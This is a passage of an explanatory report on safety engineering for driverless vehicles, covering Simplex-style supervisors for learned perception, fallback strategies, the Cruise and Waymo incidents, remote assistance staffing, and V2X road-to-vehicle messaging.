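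Synergistic Simplex adds a two-way exchange of data between the supervisor and the stack. When the supervisor rejects an action, it sends the stack the limits that the action violated, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and lets the stack plan again. If the new plan passes the check, the vehicle follows it. Otherwise the supervisor brakes. The supervisor also receives the stack's estimate of the lane boundaries, so it can brake for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, only release the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignore those further away.

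Designers normally keep learned outputs out of a safety supervisor, since an error could spread into it. Bansal and colleagues analyse when an exception is acceptable by drawing the software as a graph whose arrows show where each function sends its output. They prohibit the supervisor from using any learned output that feeds the obstacle detector it monitors. For example, a learned filter might remove raindrops from the lidar data before it reaches the obstacle detector. If the filter also deleted the points that belong to a child, both the detector and a supervisor that used the filtered data would miss the child. A supervisor that used the raw data could still detect them.

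In their analysis, the supervisor can use lane data because lane detection neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. If only obstacle detection fails, the original guarantee still holds. If lane detection also fails, neither Perception Simplex nor Synergistic Simplex, which adds the lane data, guarantees safety, and the lane data make the supervisor somewhat less protective. For example, if both functions fail and each error has a 50% chance of spreading along each connection, an error reaches the planner in 75% of cases without a supervisor, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex.

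Independence here refers only to the connections between the two functions. In the tests, lane and obstacle detection used the same camera and lidar data and the same end-to-end model. A dirty lens or a gap in the training data could affect both at once, and the graph would not show how often that happens.

The researchers tested the lane-data link in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and obstacle position:

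| Result | Learned driver alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex with lane data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in own lane: runs completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in next lane: runs completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Obstacle in next lane: time for completed runs | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

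The researchers created the fault by recording the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. The driver could not react, so the ten collisions do not show how often it misses obstacles. The useful results are that the supervisor caught the fault every time and that lane data raised the completion rate from 10% to 70% when the obstacle was in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, no supervised run was completed, because the test ended once the vehicle had braked to a stop.

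The end-to-end model could not accept limits from the supervisor, so the researchers tested replanning with another planner in the nuPlan simulator. That planner finished 29 of 39 runs (74%) in cases where it began changing lanes before reaching the supervisor's braking zone. Nobody has yet tested both links together in one driving stack.

The guarantee assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are either static or moving away from the vehicle, so the method suits a motorway with separated carriageways better than a city street. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem. The simulated roads had clear weather and no other traffic. The lidar took measurements only twice a second, so at 50 km/h the shuttle would travel 6.9 m between measurements.

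The assumption of static obstacles fails at the hidden crossing. A pedestrian standing just outside the shuttle's lane could be in its path a second later, and releasing the accelerator would hardly slow the shuttle in that time. Before treating anyone beside the lane as less urgent, the supervisor would have to use reachable sets to predict how far that person could walk.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

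The Connected Dependability Cage, developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, supervises learned perception with two monitors. One of them, the function monitor described by Aslam and colleagues, compares the lists of objects from several perception models. If the models disagree about an object's type, distance or size by more than a limit derived from the hazard analysis, the monitor raises an alarm.

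Sensors with different ranges constantly give conflicting results for distant objects, so the monitor compares their results only for objects within a "Safe Zone" around the vehicle. The zone changes with speed, steering angle and braking distance. Limiting the comparison should prevent many false alarms, but a person waiting between parked vans may be outside the zone until they are almost in the vehicle's path.

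The anomaly monitor checks for scenes that differ from the training data. It can use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar images. The network usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error can trigger an alarm. In the full design, the alarm would switch the vehicle from learned perception to the fixed lidar rules. Either monitor also starts a recording for later training, and problems that the vehicle cannot resolve go to a remote command centre.

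The researchers tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they fixed a poster of a car to a box in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model did not assign it to any vehicle class. As the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. With only two models there was no majority, so it could not determine which one was right. Stopping was sensible because the box was solid, but if both models had missed a person, they would have agreed and the function monitor would not have detected the error.

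To test the anomaly monitor, the researchers had an actor lie on the ground in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and triggered an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the perception model with the recorded data and repeated the scene. This time the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Because the scene was the same, the result provides little evidence about other people, postures or places.

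The trial did not test the switch to the fixed lidar rules. The researchers tested the monitors separately and did not measure error rates, so a manufacturer could not use the results to show that a vehicle meets a numerical risk target. The researchers plan quantitative tests on public roads.

### Detecting the edge of the ODD

An anomaly monitor cannot replace an ODD monitor, which checks measurable conditions such as rain, visibility, light, location and the age of the map. The person lying in the car park was unusual, but such a scene could occur on a clear day inside any urban ODD, while fog may be common in the training data and still be outside the ODD.

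The response can be gradual. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, a manufacturer's "control strategy" for bad weather, failures or the edge of the ODD may include a temporary speed limit, a stop or a request for remote help. If fog reduces the distance at which the shuttle reliably detects people to 15 m on a wet road, it has to slow to 33 km/h to stop in time. The monitor should react before visibility reaches the ODD limit, because otherwise the shuttle may have to stop somewhere inconvenient or dangerous.

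These conditions can be difficult to measure, as Tesla's crashes in glare and dust showed. A camera that cannot detect anything may produce the same output as one facing an empty road. The shuttle could check whether known landmarks, such as a lamp post 40 m ahead, appear in the sensor data where the map places them. If they do not, visibility or localisation is poor.

ODD limits can be fixed rules that engineers verify with standard methods. An anomaly monitor is itself a learned model and can miss unfamiliar objects or react to harmless ones, such as a new advertisement on a bus. It is useful as an extra warning and for collecting training data, but it does not meet the Simplex requirement for a simple, verified part.

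### When two safeguards fail together

The value of a supervisor depends on how often it fails at the same time as the stack. Suppose the shuttle's stack misses the person in 1 of every 10,000 hidden-pedestrian situations, and the supervisor misses 1 in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every 10 million situations, which is within the limit of 2.5 per 10 million.

Now suppose that some of the stack's misses have a cause that also defeats the supervisor. The probability that both fail is:

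P = p × (c + (1 − c) × q)

Here p is the stack's miss rate, q is the supervisor's miss rate when there is no shared cause, and c is the share of the stack's misses that have a shared cause.

| Share of stack misses with a common cause | Both fail, per 10 million situations | Compared with the limit of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.4 times |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.8 times |
| 1% | 11 | 4.4 times |
| 5% | 51 | 20 times |

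If common-cause failures make up 1% of the stack's misses, they account for 10 of the 11 double failures. Even if the supervisor caught every other miss, the shuttle would still be at four times its limit. To meet the limit, common-cause failures must stay below about 0.15% of the stack's misses, or one in 670.

Engineers would need about 2,000 independent stack misses, none with a shared cause, to conclude with 95% confidence that this share is below 0.15%. At one miss per 10,000 situations and one situation every 10 km, the shuttles would have to drive 200 million km. Engineers can find shared causes much sooner by covering sensors, cutting power supplies and replaying difficult scenes, but those tests do not measure how often each cause occurs on the route.

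Running two copies of the same software provides little protection because both contain the same design errors. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend redundancy that uses different algorithms or sensors. Even then, two computers can fail together if they share a power supply, and two independent teams can work from the same wrong requirement. If the stack and the supervisor both assume that pedestrians never move faster than 2 m/s, both may fail to handle a running child.

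### The cost of false alarms

A supervisor that can apply the brakes can also cause injuries. In aviation, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX down in two fatal crashes after false readings from a single sensor. Lala (2019) used MCAS as a case study in a talk about control systems for automated vehicles.

Even a low error rate matters when the supervisor checks the road often. Suppose the shuttle's supervisor checks 20 times a second and brakes unnecessarily once in a million checks. The shuttle would then make a needless emergency stop every 14 hours, or every 280 km at an average of 20 km/h. Its limit for all hazards together is one serious collision or comparable injury per 10 million km. If more than one in 36,000 of these stops seriously injured a standing passenger, false alarms alone would exceed that limit.

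Requiring two alarms in a row would help and would delay the response by only 0.05 s. Two false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but a cloud of spray that triggers one will probably still be there 0.05 s later. Designers can also match the response to the urgency. If a suspected obstacle is 60 m away, the shuttle can start braking gently while the sensors take more measurements, but at 24 m it has no time to wait for them.

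### Levels of fallback

Once the supervisor overrules the stack, the right fallback depends on what still works. The European Commission requires manufacturers to describe their fallback strategy when they apply for approval. A June 2026 proposal for the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would also require them to describe how the ADS responds to failures, whether it uses a fallback, relies on redundant or diverse systems, or removes functions.

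For the shuttle at 50 km/h, a sequence of fallbacks might be:

| What has happened | Fallback | Time and distance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several sensors is degraded | Continue at a lower speed | To the end of the trip | Another failure on the way |
| A main computer has failed and its backup works | Drive to a suitable stopping place | 36 s for 200 m at 20 km/h | The backup fails too |
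| Learned perception has failed and simple obstacle detection works | Brake gently in the lane | 7 s and 48 m at 2 m/s² | A missed obstacle, or a collision from behind |
| No valid plan arrives | Follow the last verified trajectory to a hard stop | 2.3 s and 16 m at 6 m/s² | Passengers fall, or the scene has changed since the plan |

Driving to a better stopping place usually leaves the shuttle in a safer position, but it takes longer and needs more working equipment. A shuttle that can no longer detect pedestrians should not spend 36 s looking for a better place to stop. Stopping within a few seconds is also risky if the shuttle is on a railway crossing or in the middle of a junction. The planner can reduce this risk by keeping the shuttle out of such places unless it can also leave them using its backup systems.

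The lowest level has to work without the main computer. The brake controller can store the latest verified trajectory and follow it if no new plan arrives for a set time. At 20 plans a second, waiting for two missing plans takes 0.1 s of the 0.5 s reaction time. The controller should finish the stop even if messages resume halfway, since a faulty connection could otherwise make the shuttle brake and accelerate repeatedly.

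### Power, brakes and steering

In a conventional car, a driver can usually still press the brake pedal and turn the wheel after an electrical failure. A driverless shuttle may have neither pedals nor a steering wheel, so its fallback needs backup power and a second way to brake and steer.

A stop takes little energy. If the backup computer, brakes and steering together use 1,200 W, they need 20 Wh to run for one minute. Hazard lights and a radio link that together use 50 W need 100 Wh to run for two hours. In this example, a battery sized only for the stop would leave the shuttle without hazard lights or a radio link while it waited for help.

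A backup brake may be weaker than the main one. If it slows the shuttle at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 50 km/h grows from 23 m to 39 m. The shuttle would have to slow to 37 km/h to stop within 23 m. It should also end the trip at the next suitable place, because it no longer has a spare brake.

Losing the steering can be more urgent. If the wheels return to straight ahead while the shuttle is taking a curve of 15 m radius at 6 m/s, with 0.75 m of free space on each side, it leaves its lane after about 4.7 m. The shuttle needs 6 m to react and stop, so braking alone cannot keep it in the lane. The backup has to take over the steering almost immediately, for example through a second motor that is already running.

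Backups can also fail unnoticed while they are not in use. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides that draws on Sha's, gives the most common formula for the probability that a part works without failure for a time t:

R(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate. Suppose a backup brake controller fails once in 100,000 hours on average. The chance that it fails during a stop lasting a few seconds is negligible. But if nobody has tested it for 1,000 hours, there is a 1% chance that it has already failed. Testing it before each ten-hour shift reduces that chance to at most 0.01%. The test must include the switch to the backup as well as the backup itself, because a working controller is useless if it never receives control.

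### The Cruise collision

A fallback can also injure someone when all its equipment works. In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023), the taxi braked but still hit the pedestrian. The taxi stopped, then pulled to the right to get out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m). The pedestrian was critically injured.

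The taxi's designers had intended its manoeuvre to reduce risk. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the Cruise system was supposed to minimise danger and disruption after a collision, and a collision detection subsystem helped choose the response. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump with another car, because a vehicle that blocks a lane can cause another crash. But the subsystem could also make the taxi pull over when it should have stayed where it was. According to an NHTSA summary, this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path.

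Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A defect at that rate would use up 6% to 62% of the shuttle's limit for all hazards. An analysis limited to failures to stop would have missed the defect. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

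The shuttle's designers could prevent this kind of injury with a simple rule that, after contact with a person or with anything the sensors cannot identify, keeps the shuttle stationary until someone has checked around and under it. The rule will sometimes leave the shuttle blocking a road after it has hit a plastic crate, and another vehicle might run into the shuttle. At urban speeds, with hazard lights on, that is probably the smaller risk. The shuttle also needs a reliable way to detect contact, since a low-speed impact with a person may jolt it less than a pothole does.

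The European Commission's rules allow an operator, on board or elsewhere, to ask the ADS of a stopped vehicle to move it to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, provided the ADS can do so safely. At that speed, the vehicle covers 6 m in less than four seconds, so an operator who cannot see under it adds little protection.

International rules are less settled. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out a gap in the draft UN reporting rules in April 2026. Manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is needed, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict on the way to the stop. A near miss during a pull-over might therefore go unrecorded, though a collision would presumably be reportable separately.

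In a September paper catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom's list of open questions included how to define the mitigated risk condition and what the vehicle must do afterwards. The United States is considering a chapter on post-crash behaviour for its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments on the proposed topics until 31 July 2027.

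## Supervising vehicles remotely

After a fallback has stopped a driverless vehicle, someone has to decide when it may move again, talk to the passengers or send a tow truck. That person usually works in a control room, sometimes on another continent. How much they improve safety depends on what they are allowed to do and how many vehicles need their help at once.

### Four kinds of remote support

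Companies and regulators use many overlapping terms for this work. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed to the UN working group that the terms be grouped into four categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The table below includes the effects of a lost link, which follow from the definitions.

| Kind | What the remote person does | Who is driving | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables an ADS feature until someone lifts the ban | The ADS until it has stopped the vehicle, then nobody | The command does not arrive, and a vehicle with a known defect may drive on |
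| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles without performing the driving task | The ADS | The trip can continue, but the control room loses track of the vehicle and its passengers |
| Remote assistance | Gives the ADS information | The ADS | The vehicle has to decide alone, take another route or wait |
| Remote driving | Performs the driving task | The remote person | Nobody is driving until an onboard fallback takes over |

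A manufacturer could protect against a lost termination command by making every vehicle stop after a few minutes without contact, but a mobile network failure would then stop the whole fleet.

Some designs combine several kinds of support. In the Connected Dependability Cage, the operator in the command centre can change the driving mode, trigger an emergency stop, drive the vehicle remotely or send someone to it. Aslam and colleagues give that operator responsibility for safety until the operator confirms that the problem is over. Waymo's ADS remains in control throughout.

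### One request, from question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes what happens when a car reaches a building site with an unusual arrangement of cones:

1. The ADS cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to a remote agent.
2. It keeps processing sensor data while it waits. If the scene changes and the doubt disappears, it can proceed without an answer.
3. The agent looks at live camera images and a 3D view of what the ADS has detected, and can rewind the images.
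4. The agent answers the question, marks a lane as closed or asks the car to use a particular lane. In the hardest cases, the agent proposes a path.
5. The ADS checks the answer against its own data and decides whether to use it.
6. If the car still cannot continue, a roadside crew comes to drive it away.

The check in step 5 works better for some answers than for others. If an agent proposes a path through a parked van, the ADS can reject the path because the sensors detect the van. The ADS has much less information for checking an answer about something it could not determine itself.

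A remote agent's mistake can undo a car's correct decision, as happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It asked an agent whether this was a school bus with active signals, the agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hit. The board's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause.

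### What operators have disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. Half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A team based only in the United States handles collisions and contact with emergency services. Waymo checks agents' driving history and criminal record, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition.

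More figures come from Senator Markey's office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which compares the answers of seven American operators. Only Waymo employs agents abroad, and it requires them to hold a local driving licence, not an American one. The companies disclosed these one-way delays between vehicle and agent:

| Operator | Delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to US centres, 250 ms to those abroad (medians) |
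| May Mobility | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No average or worst case given |

Waymo's overseas agents work with a longer delay, which Markey's office treats as a safety risk. The extra tenth of a second matters little in remote assistance, because a person needs seconds to read a question and study the images. The agents' lack of an American licence is a better objection, because some questions depend on local traffic rules. But basing agents in the United States does not rule out mistakes, since the one who misjudged the school bus was in Michigan.

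All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help, so nobody outside Waymo can judge whether 70 agents are enough. Little information is available on response times either. In one emergency in Austin, a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car and nearly a minute more to switch off the ADS and drive it away. According to Waymo, the whole episode took less than three minutes (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026).

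### What a delay costs in remote driving

If someone drives the illustrative shuttle remotely at 50 km/h, and the images and commands together take 0.3 s to travel, the shuttle covers 13.9 m/s × 0.3 s = 4.2 m during that delay. If the remote driver also needs 1 s to react, the shuttle travels 18.1 m before it brakes and another 16.1 m while braking. It stops after 34 m, compared with 23 m when the ADS drives.

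At 10 mph (16 km/h), the same delay adds only 1.3 m, and the shuttle stops in about 7.5 m. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to that speed. Waymo's limit is lower. Some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they have done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

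Average link performance is a poor basis for judging whether remote driving is safe, because the link may be at its worst just when a pedestrian steps out. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of as little as 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance.

### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of busy agents is:

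B = N × h ÷ T

N is the number of vehicles, h is how long each request occupies an agent, and T is the time between one vehicle's successive requests. If 1,000 shuttles each need 30 s of help every 20 minutes (1,200 s), then B, the average number of agents busy at once, is 1,000 × 30 ÷ 1,200 = 25. Requests sometimes bunch by chance, so the control room might employ 35 people per shift to keep waiting times short.

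If a city-wide event makes every shuttle request help every 2 minutes, B rises to 1,000 × 30 ÷ 120 = 250. The 35 agents can answer only 70 requests a minute, so each shuttle gets an answer about once every 14 minutes. It drives for 90 s, waits for about 12 minutes, and then receives 30 s of help. At any moment, roughly 860 of the 1,000 shuttles are waiting, and if they stop while they wait, most of the fleet is stationary in the street.

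By the same arithmetic, Waymo's 70 agents could help each of 3,000 cars roughly once every 21 minutes if each request took 30 s and they did nothing else. Waymo's real requests may be shorter or rarer, and some cars are always parked, but a tenfold rise in demand would be hard for any control room to handle.

Operators can put urgent requests first. Motional ranks requests partly by their safety implications. This may get a car out of an ambulance's way sooner, but it does not shorten the queue.

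### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go.

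Waymo (2026) gave California's public utilities commission a fuller account. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and were answered more slowly. Some cars stood at junctions until an answer came. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The 1,593 stops include some with ordinary causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

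According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, Waymo counts 62 cars that people had to retrieve. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. First responders moved cars in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of only two.

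The accounts also differ on when the trouble began. Waymo reports no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but at 2:20 pm firefighters arriving at the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly, as most reports came between 6 and 8 pm. SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot use its records to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. The records probably undercount incidents, because city staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

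### How a city's failure becomes the fleet's

It is reasonable for a single car to stop and request remote help at a junction where the signals are out. But the power cut affected all of Waymo's cars in the area, and because they ran similar software, they sent the same request to the same group of agents. Staffing for an average of 25 busy agents works only if requests are largely independent, and the power cut made them correlated. It was a common-cause failure of both the signals and the remote help meant to compensate for their loss.

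Other effects made the situation worse. Waymo's own facilities lost power, so the company had begun recalling cars at about 3 pm. According to SFCTA's account of a hearing, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests also slowed answers on the emergency hotline. Stopped cars then blocked other cars. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if agents treat each car as a separate case.

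A mobile network failure could be more serious, because then no agent could answer. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition when they cannot contact an agent in time. That is sensible for one vehicle, but a network failure could cause hundreds to stop within minutes of each other.

Waymo is mainly trying to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote agents. An alert now warns staff when requests about unlit traffic lights surge, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there cross with fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at some junctions, which matters more if agents had often told cars not to cross. The regional message also introduces a new risk, since a mistaken or forged one would affect every car in the area.

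Two later stoppages in San Francisco had other causes. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of battery power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. More agents would not have helped the cars that had run out of power. On 18 November, Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm and then paused the service, but cars still got stuck at two flooded places, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The freeway suspension a day earlier was deliberate and applied to the five areas where Waymo's cars had been using freeways, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

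### Legal duties

Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, the AFGBV, requires technical supervision for vehicles at Level 4 and above. A fleet's control room may provide this supervision (van Kempen, Lampe and colleagues, 2023, *AUTOtech.agil*). Under the German Road Traffic Act, the technical supervisor is a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres.

California's rules concentrate on stoppages and on contact with emergency services. Operators must report each "stoppage event", which the utilities commission defines as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports, so the city cannot find out where Waymo's cars stop or for how long. A state law, AB 1777, covers communication with first responders and the areas around emergencies that vehicles must avoid. While reviewing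 a Waymo application in 2026, commission staff also asked for the company's procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026). The motor vehicle department can act faster than the commission. Its November order against freeway driving cited an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

San Francisco has asked the state to go further by requiring emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

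No US federal standard governs remote assistance. Senator Markey has announced a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, the permitted delay, and reporting (Senator Markey's office, 2026). NHTSA plans to add a chapter on remote assistance to its voluntary guidance. In Britain, the Law Commission advised the government on remote driving in February 2023 and treated accountability for staff abroad as a separate problem. Australia's transport commission (NTC, 2024) proposed measures covering remote assistance and monitoring as well as remote driving.

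None of the rules on licences, location or delay would have shortened the queue in San Francisco. The British paper to the UN group comes closer to addressing this problem, because it suggests possible requirements for how an ADS must perform when it expects remote support and does not get it.

### Can a remote person serve as a safety layer?

Remote agents can correct a mistake only if they know about it. Waymo's agents do not monitor the cars continuously and respond only to requests from them. If the shuttle's perception misses a pedestrian behind the parked vans, the shuttle does not send a request. Remote assistance therefore does not help the shuttle stay within the limit of 2.5 failures in 10 million such situations.

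Constant watching would not solve this. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after about half an hour. A remote observer of a shuttle that almost never fails has a similar task. Even an alert observer with a 0.3 s delay would need the 34 m calculated above to stop the shuttle, so could not stop it in time for a person who steps out 15 m ahead.

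An agent who answers a question has a different difficulty. They must understand within seconds what is happening and what is likely to happen next (situational awareness). Someone in the Austin car would have watched the bus stop and extend its arms, but the agent had to work this out from a screen. It is not known whether that caused the mistake. One case is also not enough to estimate an error rate. If agents in the 1,000-shuttle fleet were wrong once in 1,000 answers, they would still give three wrong answers an hour on an ordinary day, and the ADS would have to catch each one.

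All seven companies told Markey's office that it would. The school bus case is a reason not to rely on that assurance. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) disputes that a car is in autonomous mode while it is asking for help. Whether the car is called autonomous at that moment matters less for safety than what it does if the answer is wrong or never comes.

Remote staff are more useful once a vehicle has stopped. After a Waymo car hit a child, who reported minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Agents have time to think during this kind of work, and a delay of a few tenths of a second makes no difference.

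The shuttle's safety case should therefore credit remote staff with helping the shuttle recover, but not with preventing collisions. It should also specify how long the shuttle may wait for a reply and what it does after that. At the signalised junction, the shuttle should contact remote staff before it crosses the stop line, so that if no reply comes, it blocks only one lane and a fire engine on the other road can still get through.

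## Connecting the vehicle to roads and other vehicles

A message from a traffic signal or roadside camera can reach a vehicle in about a tenth of a second, while remote staff need seconds to answer a question. These V2X messages can therefore help with decisions too urgent for a person in a control room, provided the vehicle can handle late or missing messages.

### What each message contains

European standards define a separate message type for each purpose. In *ICT4CART Reference Architecture*, Adaktylos, Allmer and colleagues (2019) build a test network for automated vehicles around several of these message types. American messages have similar contents but different names and formats.

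| Message | Contents | Decision it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle status (CAM) | The sender's position, speed, heading and size, up to ten times a second | Whether to yield to a bus hidden by a building |
| Hazard warning (DENM) | Type, place and expected duration of a hazard | Where to start slowing for a stopped lorry |
| Signal phase and timing (SPATEM), with a junction layout (MAPEM) | Current colour for each lane and expected time of the next change | Whether to slow down before the light changes |
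| Collective perception (CPM) | Positions and speeds of objects the sender has detected | Whether to expect a person behind parked vans |
| Manoeuvre coordination (MCM) | Planned paths and requests for space | When to merge |
| Road-works data | Place, dates and closed lanes | Which route and lane to take |

A status message describes only the vehicle that sends it. A pedestrian without a transmitter can appear in a collective perception message only if another vehicle or a roadside sensor has detected them.

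Signal timing data lets a vehicle prepare for a light change before its cameras can detect it. Suppose the illustrative shuttle approaches its signalised junction at 50 km/h and the amber light lasts 3 s. The shuttle covers 42 m in that time, but needs 55 m to react and stop at a comfortable 2 m/s². If the light turns amber when the shuttle is between 42 m and 55 m from the stop line, the shuttle must either brake harder or cross on red. If it receives the time of the change in advance, it can start slowing earlier. Many signals adapt to traffic, so the predicted time can be wrong, and the shuttle should still enter the junction only when its cameras detect a green light. A power cut like the one in San Francisco could shut down the transmitter together with the lights.

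Manoeuvre coordination is harder because one vehicle relies on what another has agreed to do. A van may agree to open a gap for the shuttle and then brake for a cyclist, or its reply may get lost. The shuttle should therefore move into the gap only when its own sensors confirm that there is room, and keep a fail-safe trajectory available in case the gap closes.

### Road-works data

A driver can understand a notice such as "right lane closed near the bridge on weekday nights", but planning software needs coordinates, lane numbers and times. Europe's DATEX II and the American Work Zone Data Exchange are common formats for such data. The American format lets a road authority mark whether it has verified a position or only estimated it.

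Correctly formatted data can still be misread or out of date. If the register counts lanes from the kerb and the vehicle's map counts them from the middle of the road, a vehicle on a three-lane road will apply "lane 1 closed" to the wrong lane. Crews also move cones, so the works may not start at the registered position. If they begin 200 m earlier, a vehicle at 50 km/h reaches them 14 s sooner than expected. The vehicle should therefore look for cones well before the registered start, avoid any lane that the register lists as closed, and never treat a lane as open only because the register lists it as open. These precautions would also help in closed-lane incidents like Waymo's in 2026, provided the authority had entered the closure in time.

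van Kempen and colleagues propose that a municipal control centre handle road closures and coordinate the control rooms of all fleets in a city. One authoritative source would spare each operator from discovering the same closure separately, but an error in it would affect every fleet.

The US transport department is directing $20 million to projects that share highway data between states, with work-zone safety among the priorities, according to FleetOwner's *DOT directs $20 million to launch Great American Digital Corridors program* (2026). USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) reports earlier results from Indiana, where trucks that warned drivers of queues before road works cut hard braking by about 80%. Drivers could see the trucks' warnings as well as get alerts through their navigation systems, so the digital data may account for only part of the effect.

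### Competing radio technologies

Vehicles can exchange messages directly using either of two families of radio technology. One derives from Wi-Fi and is called ITS-G5 in Europe and DSRC in the United States. The other, cellular V2X (C-V2X), derives from mobile phone technology but can work without a base station. Both use frequencies around 5.9 GHz, but a vehicle equipped with only one cannot read messages sent using the other.

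In *Multi-Radio 5G Architecture for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, an early comparison, Mavromatis, Tassi and colleagues (2018) gave a delay of at most 10 ms for DSRC and 20–80 ms for direct C-V2X. They also warned that DSRC can slow down badly in dense traffic because its transmitters do not coordinate. C-V2X has developed since then, and for a vehicle that takes 500 ms to react, compatibility with nearby transmitters matters more than the difference in delay.

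Adaktylos and colleagues send the same traffic signal data over both ITS-G5 and the ordinary mobile network, and place servers close to base stations to reduce delay. Using two routes protects against the failure of one radio link, but not against a faulty signal controller that sends wrong data over both.

### Roll-out in China, the United States and Europe

China has chosen C-V2X. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026) reports that the country had more than 11,000 intelligent roadside units by early 2026, and that carmakers fitted C-V2X to 344,000 new passenger cars, 4% of the total, in the first half of the year. Carmakers have been reluctant to pay for equipment that buyers do not notice. A draft standard from July would make C-V2X compulsory in new commercial buses and lorries 25 months after the standard takes effect, and an unnamed industry source told 范 that work has begun on a wider requirement.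 China's car safety rating will also add C-V2X tests in 2027.

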